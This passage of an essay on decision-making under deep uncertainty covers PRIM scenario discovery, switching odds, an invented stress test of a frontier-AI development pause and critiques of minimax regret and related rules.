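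Analysts first label each simulated future as a failure or a success. Most then use the patient rule induction method, or PRIM, an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM treats each future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertain input, and starts with a box that contains every point. For each input, it tests cutting off a thin slice at the top or bottom of the range, so nine inputs give 18 possible cuts. Every slice contains the same share of the remaining points, typically 5 or 10 per cent. PRIM makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures, then repeats the process.

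The method is called "patient" because each cut removes only a thin slice. After trimming, PRIM can add slices back if that doesn't lower the proportion of failures. It produces a series of boxes, each inside the one before, and the analyst chooses among them.

Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, give the three criteria for choosing:

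- Coverage is the number of failures in the box divided by the number of failures overall.
- Density is the number of failures in the box divided by the number of futures in the box.
- Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box and use it.

There is no agreed measure of interpretability, so analysts usually count the boxes and the conditions that define each one. A common recommendation is to use no more than three or four boxes, with two or three conditions each. The criteria conflict because a bigger box contains more of the failures but usually also more successes, and a box that fits the failures closely usually needs more conditions.

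### The biofuel case

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert's best-known example, published in 2010, concerns a proposed American renewable energy requirement that might prove too expensive. Their data contain 882 futures, each defined by nine uncertain inputs, and the policy fails in 89 of them, about 10 per cent. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, repeats the analysis with the original data. Its results differ slightly from the published ones because the package works a little differently from the original program.

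| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Six conditions | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Four conditions | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Three conditions | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

PRIM first returns the box with six conditions. The policy fails in every case inside it, but the box misses 44 of the 89 failures, and few officials could keep track of six conditions at once. Following Bryant and Lempert, the tutorial goes back to a larger box with four conditions.

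Two checks test whether each of the four conditions belongs. The first repeats the search on ten random resamples of the data. Three conditions appeared every time, and the fourth, the cost of making fuel from woody plants and grasses, appeared in nine. The second check estimates the probability that a condition would help by chance. This was about 16 per cent for the cost condition and close to zero for the other three, so the tutorial drops the cost condition.

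The remaining box contains futures in which the supply of plant material is in the lower part of its range, the fallback price for more of it is high, and demand doesn't fall much when prices rise. The policy fails in 72 per cent of the futures inside the box and in 21 of the 787 outside it, or nearly 3 per cent. PRIM found no second box among these that was good enough, so about a quarter of the failures have no simple explanation.

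### What odds would justify switching

The 72 per cent density describes the futures that the analysts sampled from ranges they chose, so it isn't a probability. The analysts can ask how likely the futures in the box would have to be for another option to be better, instead of estimating how likely they are.

Suppose the current plan does worse than the alternative by an average of *a* points inside the box and better by an average of *b* points outside it. If *p* is the probability of being in the box, switching pays when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, which means that

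*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In the standard example, racing fails in H, so *a* is 60. If everything outside H is E, *b* is 40 and the switching probability is 40 per cent. If everything outside H is R, *b* is 70 and the switching probability is about 54 per cent. A leader who thinks the chance of H is below 40 per cent should therefore race, and one who thinks it is above 54 per cent should pause. Between those figures, the choice depends on how likely E is compared with R.

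This helps when two advisers cannot agree on the chance of H, because their estimates may still both be well above the range or both well below it. If the estimates fall on opposite sides, the advisers at least know which fact they are arguing about.

Robalino and Lempert worked out odds of this kind for the carbon policies and concluded that a government should prefer the combination to the tax alone if it gives odds of about one to two, or a one in three chance, that the benefits of early adoption to others are important. For this figure, they put some weight on the standard economic world and divided the rest equally among five other kinds of world. They did the same for levels of climate damage. A different division could give different odds, so the threshold also depends on judgments about likelihood.

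RAND also used the approach in a debate over terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress agreed to pay part of the losses from very large attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the programme. RAND ran a model with 17 uncertain inputs thousands of times. Whether the programme saved taxpayers money depended mostly on two of them, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much of the uninsured losses Congress would choose to pay for anyway.

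The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to the uninsured, and concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed this conclusion, which they could show without predicting how Congress would behave. Congress renewed the programme. The claim that the analysis influenced that decision is RAND's own, but the finding does not depend on it.

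### How far to trust the boxes

PRIM can be unreliable when there are few simulations. Suppose analysts run 400 futures and cut 5 per cent of the remaining futures at a time, so that the first slice contains 20. If the true failure rate in that part of the space is 20 per cent, the slice could easily show 10 or 30 per cent by chance. After 20 cuts, each slice has only about seven futures, and PRIM may well remove the wrong slice. A second set of 400 simulations could produce quite a different box.

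*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) proposes training a random forest on the simulations, using it to predict the outcomes of many new futures, and running PRIM on the predictions. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. It is harder for people to interpret than a box but steadier when data are scarce. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this method reduced the number of simulations needed by 75 per cent on average, which matters when each run is slow. However, if the forest is wrong about part of the space, adding more predictions will make the error look better supported without correcting it.

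Another problem is the shape of the box, since each of its sides sets a limit on one input at a time. If a plan fails whenever one input exceeds another, the failures lie on one side of a diagonal line, and a box can only approximate that. Ter Horst and colleagues compared PRIM with two methods that divide the space by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. One of these, CART, also asks about a single input at a time, and the other, HHCART(D), can ask about weighted sums of inputs, which allows slanted boundaries. They generated 10,000 points for each of two artificial patterns with some noise around the edges:

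| Pattern of failures | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The slanted boundaries helped little on the tilted rectangle, though four slanted lines would have matched it exactly. On the barbell they captured more failures but at a lower density, and the single region took four formulas to define. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. That seems fair for people who need a result they can explain, but the test covers only two patterns with two inputs each, and they chose the PRIM boxes by hand.

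CART's boxes were much less dense on the biofuel data than on these patterns. CART divided the space into eight boxes. The best box uses two conditions and has 61 per cent coverage and 64 per cent density. Adding the next-best box raises coverage to 83 per cent and lowers density to 57 per cent.

None of these algorithms can correct a badly chosen definition of failure. Under the water agency's definition, a plan that cost 19 per cent too much was a success, while plans that cost 21 per cent too much and three times too much were equal failures. If some failures are extinctions and others are expensive delays, analysts would need to label them separately and look for a box for each.

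There is also little evidence about whether people who use the method make better decisions. Lempert's 2019 chapter lists more extensive evaluation of the method's effects as future work. Officials in the water and insurance cases found the analysis useful, but those cases can't show how the officials would have fared without it.

### A pause with three unknowns

Robust decision making has barely reached AI policy. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that some transformation of society is inevitable and that, because predictions can undermine trust, experts should inform the public by using many models and looking for robust solutions. His summary doesn't single out AI. In 2026, someone proposed a shared model that would generate tens of thousands of futures for AI policy groups to test their plans on, but knew of nobody doing this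 for AI governance. The closest thing so far seems to be Gan's comparison of six rules under ten versions of safety research. It is a similar stress test, but ten versions are too few for an algorithm such as PRIM to search.

An invented example shows how a small study might work. Suppose the leader will pause until researchers have made frontier AI safe, and that three things are uncertain:

- The lead over rivals is between 3 and 30 months, in steps of 3.
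- The safety research takes between 3 and 30 months, in steps of 3.
- Compliance, the share of the rivals' development that stops, is between 0 and 90 per cent, in steps of 10.

This gives 1,000 futures. Rivals who ignore the pause completely gain a month on the leader every month, and rivals who stop 40 per cent of their work gain 0.6 of a month. The pause fails if they catch up before the research is finished:

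research time × (1 − compliance) > lead

For example, if the research takes 20 months and compliance is 40 per cent, the leader needs a lead of 12 months. The pause fails in 239 of the 1,000 futures. Here are two boxes, chosen by hand:

| Lead at most | Research takes at least | Compliance at most | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 15 months | 50% | 108 | 105 | 44% | 97% |
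| 15 months | 12 months | 60% | 245 | 181 | 76% | 74% |

The larger box is more useful for planning, and the smaller one would make a better alarm. Neither fits the failures exactly, because the true boundary is curved. An analyst who knew the formula could combine the three inputs into one, the months of lead remaining when the research ends, and describe every failure with a single condition. With a realistic model nobody would know the formula, but analysts could use the boxes to start looking for it.

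The next step is to revise the plan. If inspections halve the work that rivals continue during the pause, the number of failures falls from 239 to 99. Doubling the speed of safety research would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies the two factors. So in this model a government should spend its next dollar on whichever is cheaper to improve.

The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. If success requires the leader to finish with at least three months of its lead left, the original plan fails in 339 futures instead of 239.

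The switching odds depend on the payoffs, which in the standard example are 60 for a successful pause and 0 for a failed one. If all futures within each region are equally likely, the pause averages about 16 inside the larger box and 55 outside it. If the leader thinks racing is worth 40 on average, it should switch to racing when the chance that the future falls in the larger box exceeds about 39 per cent. The threshold falls to 14 per cent if racing is worth 50 and rises to 64 per cent if it is worth 30.

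These thresholds vary so much because the sketch reduces what may be the most important unknown, whether racing would be safe, to a single number for the value of racing. A proper study would make it a fourth input and score racing in every future. The leader would then have to say what odds of H would change its mind. Without that input, the decision to pause could seem to depend only on inspections and research budgets.

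A shared model would also spread its mistakes, because policy groups that all test their plans on it are likely to overlook the same things. If the groups each thought the problem through separately, some might notice a danger that the others miss.

The boxes do suggest what a review should measure. During a pause, the leader could track its remaining lead, the pace of safety research and the extent of compliance, and resume development if all three moved into the dangerous region. The water agency could rely on this kind of review because rainfall can be measured directly. But a rival that breaks the pause will try to hide it, so the leader may not learn that compliance was poor until most of its lead has gone.

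## Whether probabilities come back in

Analysts who test a pause on 1,000 simulated futures don't give the futures probabilities, but they do decide which futures to generate and how many of each kind. The other rules for choosing without probabilities leave similar decisions to the people who use them. A critic can therefore argue as follows:

1. The option a rule recommends depends on which states people list, how they divide them, what optimism index they set, or how they count futures.
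2. People defend each of these choices by saying that some possibilities are more credible than others.
3. Calling one possibility more credible than another means calling it more likely.

If all three premises are true, the rules rely on comparisons of likelihood, which their inventors wanted to avoid.

### Verdicts that survive a change of states

The standard example supports the premise that the verdict depends on such choices. Minimax regret switches from racing to pausing if the leader drops R, or splits H into pauses that go well and pauses that go badly. A rule that counts the futures in which an option has a small regret can also favour pausing if analysts list H ten times. The optimism index matters less, since every index above 0 favours racing, but it decides the choice if pausing is worth 20 in R.

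The minimax regret choice is more stable on other menus. Suppose the leader can also choose the cautious form of racing that pays 90 in E, 50 in H and 60 in R. Its regret is 10 in every state, so its average regret is 10 whatever the probabilities are. Even someone who knew the true probabilities could gain at most 10 points on average by choosing something else. Cautious racing is still the minimax regret choice if the leader drops E or R. If the leader drops H, full racing is better, but by only 10 points.

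Wald had a similar idea. According to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), he argued that someone without probabilities could reasonably look for results that are satisfactory in every state. An option whose largest regret is small meets that standard, and the critic's argument does little to weaken it. Racing and pausing, with largest regrets of 60 and 70, are far from meeting the standard.

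### Listing a state and weighing it

Defenders can also reply that listing a state as possible is a weaker judgment than assigning it a probability. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), Manski has the planner first specify the states that might be true, then either place probabilities on them or use a rule that doesn't need them. A leader can therefore list both H and R without judging which is likelier.

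This is a good but incomplete reply, because the leader also leaves states out. Someone who lists R and omits a plague that only advanced AI could stop presumably thinks R is more credible than the plague. That treats every listed state as likelier than every omitted one. It is a comparison of likelihood, though a much rougher one than a probability, and it doesn't rank H against R. The leader could avoid it entirely only by omitting nothing except what the evidence rules out, and few people could do that consistently.

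A leader can sometimes justify a division of the states without appealing to likelihood, for example by separating states that have different causes. But the critic's argument is strongest when the leader merges states with different payoffs, as in the single column for "a dangerous world", because merging them puts a probability directly into the table.

The premise about credibility fits the optimism index worst. Binmore's argument for an index of one half is about consistency, and a government that sets an index as general policy is choosing how cautious to be. Neither implies that any state is more credible than another. The index works like a probability only when people adjust it according to how promising a particular option looks.

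### Letting chance choose between racing and pausing

The critic has another argument, which doesn't depend on how people defend their choices. So far the leader has had to pick one option. Suppose the leader can also let a lottery decide, for instance by drawing one of thirteen cards.

If the lottery picks racing with probability *q*, the expected regret is 40(1 − *q*) in E, 60*q* in H and 70(1 − *q*) in R. Raising *q* increases the regret in H and reduces it in R, so the largest regret is smallest where those two are equal:

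60*q* = 70(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 7/13

At that point the expected regret is about 32.3 in both H and R, and about 18.5 in E. So a leader who races on seven of the thirteen cards reduces the largest expected regret from 60 to 32.3. (This is the regret before the draw. Afterwards the leader is either racing or pausing, and could still lose 60 or 70.)

Someone who assigns definite probabilities of 7/13 to H, 6/13 to R and 0 to E has an expected regret of 60 × 7/13 from racing and 70 × 6/13 from pausing, both about 32.3 points. They are therefore indifferent between racing, pausing and any lottery between the two, all of which have the same expected regret.

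The two figures match because 7/13 and 6/13 are the least favourable prior. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with before seeing any evidence, and the least favourable one makes the smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. The lottery keeps expected regret at or below 32.3 in every state, and therefore under any probabilities over the states. No prior can raise the smallest achievable expected regret above 32.3, and 7/13 and 6/13 raise it exactly that high. In Wald's imagined game, Nature would use these probabilities to choose states at random if it wanted to do the leader the most harm.

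So a leader who minimises the largest regret, with lotteries allowed, chooses something that is also best for a person with particular probabilities. Those probabilities would be very strange beliefs, though a critic may say they were in the rule all along. The leader listed E as a real possibility, but the least favourable prior gives it no chance. The 7/13 for H is 70 divided by the sum of 60 and 70, so if winning the race were worth 90 instead of 70, H would get 60 per cent. Valuing winning more is no reason to change one's mind about whether rushed AI is catastrophic.

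The prior also changes with the menu. Adding the crash safety programme, which pays 20, 95 and 0, has this effect:

| Options available | E | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing and pausing | 0% | 54% | 46% |
| Racing, pausing and the crash programme | 39% | 45% | 16% |

Nobody has learned anything about AI or rivals between the two rows. Lim and Park make the general point that a least favourable prior belongs to a particular decision problem and need not represent anyone's beliefs. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) likewise treats the prior as following from the problem, so nobody has to specify how likely the states are.

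Maximin gives further evidence that the prior doesn't explain the choice. With lotteries allowed, maximin no longer ties and picks racing with probability 6/13, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 32.3 in every state. The prior that limits the best achievable expected payoff to that level is again 7/13 for H and 6/13 for R. So the same prior goes with two different lotteries, and someone who held it would have no reason to prefer either.

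Minimax regret can still look unwise. In an example that Lim and Park adapt from earlier work, a government has studies of a policy from two other locations, each with a standard error of 1 point. The government knows that the effect at home differs from the effect in the first location by at most 2 points and from the effect in the second by at most 1. Under minimax regret, it ignores the first study and adopts the policy only if the second finds no harm. If the first study finds a gain of 5 points and the second a loss of 0.05, the government rejects the policy, although the first study alone suggests a gain at home of at least 1 point after allowing for sampling error and the difference between locations.

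Every least favourable prior in this example assigns probability one to the effect at home being about 1.13 points, either up or down. Defenders can truthfully say that the government did not believe this, but they still have to explain why it should reject the policy.

### What the complete class theorem establishes

A more general result, the complete class theorem, goes back to Wald. In one version, where there are finitely many states and options and the chooser can use lotteries, an option or lottery is undominated exactly when it has the highest expected payoff for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

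The essay *Complete Class* illustrates why lotteries matter. Suppose there are two states and three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

Neither B nor C dominates A, but A never has the highest expected payoff, whatever the probabilities. The expected payoffs of B and C always add up to 11, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more. Tossing a fair coin to choose between B and C gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in each state, and this lottery dominates A.

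If the chooser can't use lotteries, maximin picks A, and so does minimax regret, because A's largest regret is 8 and the others' is 9. No probabilities would support that choice, so the critic can't say that the rules rely on hidden ones. But the choice also counts against the rules, because A yields only 2 and a coin toss would average 5.5.

The proof is easiest to see with two states. Each option is a point on a graph, with its payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. The lotteries fill in the area between these points, making a shape with no dents. An undominated choice lies on the upper right edge of the shape, where we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives the relative weights of the two states. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are the probabilities.

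In the standard example, a person who maximises expected payoff pauses when

60 × P(H) > 40 × P(E) + 70 × P(R)

and races when the inequality goes the other way. The theorem lets an observer describe a leader who races as having some probabilities that favour racing, and a great many do. It doesn't follow that the leader has any, or that the same ones would fit the leader's next decision.

The theorem also doesn't help the leader choose. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* that knowing some method based on probabilities is at least as good as yours is little use if nobody can say which one. A method can be undominated and still perform badly, for example if it relies on a firm belief in the wrong state. He prefers procedures such as minimax rules because they give people a way to reach a decision, and where such a rule matches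 a prior, it also identifies which prior to use.

A commenter on the essay objected that probabilistic thinking is meant to be a background theory rather than a toolbox of methods, so when some other method works, there should be a probabilistic explanation of why. That may be right, but an explanation after the event doesn't give a leader who has to act now a number for H.

The weights also needn't be probabilities. *Complete Class* points out that the same proof works if the columns stand for people instead of states. A choice that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another then maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, where the weights are how much each person counts. A defender of minimax regret might likewise say that a weight on H reflects how much the leader cares about avoiding failure there. But I find it hard to see what that could add, since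 the payoffs already include how bad failure in H would be.

### Counting futures and counting probabilities

The charge can be made more directly against robust decision making. Its developers present it as a descendant of the domain criterion, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Starr's rule gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the states and picks the option that has the highest expected payoff under the largest share of those assignments. He thought this was better than treating the states as equally likely, because it doesn't depend on one particular set of probabilities.

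In the standard example, the probability assignments form a triangle whose corners stand for certainty of E, H and R. Pausing is best in the area around the H corner, about 28 per cent of the triangle, and racing is best in the rest, so the domain criterion picks racing. But if we list H twice, with identical payoffs, pausing is best on about 54 per cent of the assignments, and the criterion picks pausing. Weighting all the assignments equally is therefore just as sensitive to duplicate states as weighting the states equally.

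Mogensen and Thorstad argue that robust satisficing, their name for choosing the option that does acceptably well over the widest range of possibilities, needs something similar. They begin with the usual complaint about relying on a best guess, which is that the best policy according to one set of probabilities may be terrible according to others that the evidence doesn't rule out. The complaint must be that too many of these other sets count against the policy, because at least one counts against almost any policy, and if one were enough, almost no policy would be acceptable.

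But to say that more sets of probabilities favour one policy than another, we need a way to measure how large a collection of sets is. This measure looks very much like a probability that the correct set lies in that collection. Savage had already objected that such probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. If a leader who refused to give H a probability thinks its correct chance is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 60 per cent, the leader has in effect given H a 40 per cent chance.

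Mogensen and Thorstad's partial reply is that a measure over a collection is a probability only if exactly one member is the true one. Some philosophers, including James M. Joyce, hold that when the evidence is incomplete, the right response is the whole range of probabilities, and no single member is correct. On this view, counting the members that favour a policy is like counting votes on a committee, where a majority can decide without anyone being right.

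They are not sure how persuasive this is. People may find it natural to count the members only because they think of the count as a probability. Researchers in this field also often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that there is a correct set nobody has found.

The reply fails completely when analysts count futures instead of sets of probabilities, as most studies that use robust decision making do. Exactly one future will occur, so the condition for a probability is met. Mogensen and Thorstad report that an early measure of robustness, proposed in 1972, scored a first step by the share of acceptable outcomes that the step would leave open. They add that the 1972 proposal acknowledged that this is the same as treating every outcome as equally likely, with acceptable ones worth 1 and the rest worth 0.

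That seems decisive against choosing a plan by the count alone. If analysts list H ten times and pausing wins ten of the twelve futures, the result can guide a leader only if H deserves ten-twelfths of the weight. But it doesn't count against everything RAND does. Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails doesn't require the futures to be equally likely, and with the switching odds, decision makers judge for themselves how likely those conditions are.

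Mogensen and Thorstad also compare the rules to voting systems. Under the domain criterion, each set of probabilities counts as one vote for the option that does best under it, so similar options can split the vote. If the leader listed three slightly different versions of racing and they split its votes equally, each would get 24 per cent and pausing would win with 28. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where voters can support every option they find acceptable. Similar options then no longer split the vote, if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed.

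RAND's usual standard, a small regret, depends on which other options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, although every policy would have a regret of 0. An absolute threshold would make the results depend less on the available options, but someone would still have to measure how many of the possibilities meet it.

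### Comparisons and ranges instead of exact numbers

Defenders can accept that likelihood matters but deny that anyone needs exact probabilities. Someone who thinks R is at least as likely as H should race, because 70 × P(R) is then larger than 60 × P(H) whatever the chance of E. Someone who thinks E is at least one and a half times as likely as H should also race. Pausing takes a stronger judgment, because it is certain to have the higher expected payoff only if H is at least a sixth more likely than E and R combined.

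This reply doesn't refute the critic's conclusion, which was only that the rules rely on comparing likelihoods. But it makes the conclusion much less worrying, since rough comparisons are easier to defend than numerical probabilities. It also makes minimax regret unnecessary in these cases, because the comparison already settles the choice.

Many leaders won't be able to make even these comparisons. Manski suggests in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that people who face real decisions often can't state a credible prior. They may still be able to give a range of probabilities. Suppose the leader says only that each state has at least a 25 per cent chance. Pausing has the higher expected payoff by 2.5 points if H has its maximum probability of 50 per cent, but racing is better by 30 points if R does.

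Rules for choosing with a range of probabilities treat this disagreement differently. A permissive rule allows any option that is best for some probabilities in the range, so it allows both options. A strict rule allows only an option that is best for all of the probabilities, so it allows neither. Minimising the largest expected regret across the range picks racing, by 30 to 45. Mogensen and Thorstad complain that rules like the permissive and strict ones let a single set of probabilities at the edge of the range override all the others. The leader might well have the same complaint about a strict rule that forbids racing because of a possible 2.5-point loss.

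*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* reduces that problem by letting people give less weight to probabilities they trust less. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* suggests a simpler compromise, which is to give a single prior a weight from 0 to 1, where 0 means following minimax regret and 1 means relying entirely on the prior.

Suppose the leader's best guess is 20 per cent for E, 60 for H and 20 for R. On that guess, the average regret is 36 for racing and 22 for pausing, while the largest regrets are 60 and 70. If the leader takes a weighted average of each option's average and largest regret, pausing has the lower result once the average regret gets more than about 42 per cent of the weight. Choosing the weight means deciding how far to trust the guess. That is still a judgment about likelihood, but someone who distrusts their own numbers can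 make it honestly.

A last reply is that rules without probabilities expose judgments that a single number would hide. Steinhardt argues this for worst-case methods in statistics. Their users typically state an assumption, such as that at least one model on a list is nearly right, and the guaranteed limit on the error if it holds. Someone who uses probabilities instead assumes that the data came from the prior, and it can be very hard to work out what that involves.

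Something similar is true of regret tables. A leader who says "my largest regret from racing is 60" has to show the states and payoffs, so an opponent can see that adding a better kind of pause would change the answer. If the leader said only that racing had the higher expected value, the opponent would have less to argue with.

That is a good reason to draw up the table, but it doesn't answer any of the critic's premises. A leader can publish probabilities as well, and anyone can then use the inequality for pausing to check which of them matter. A table can also hide probabilities, such as the odds behind the 60 for a pause in H in the standard example.
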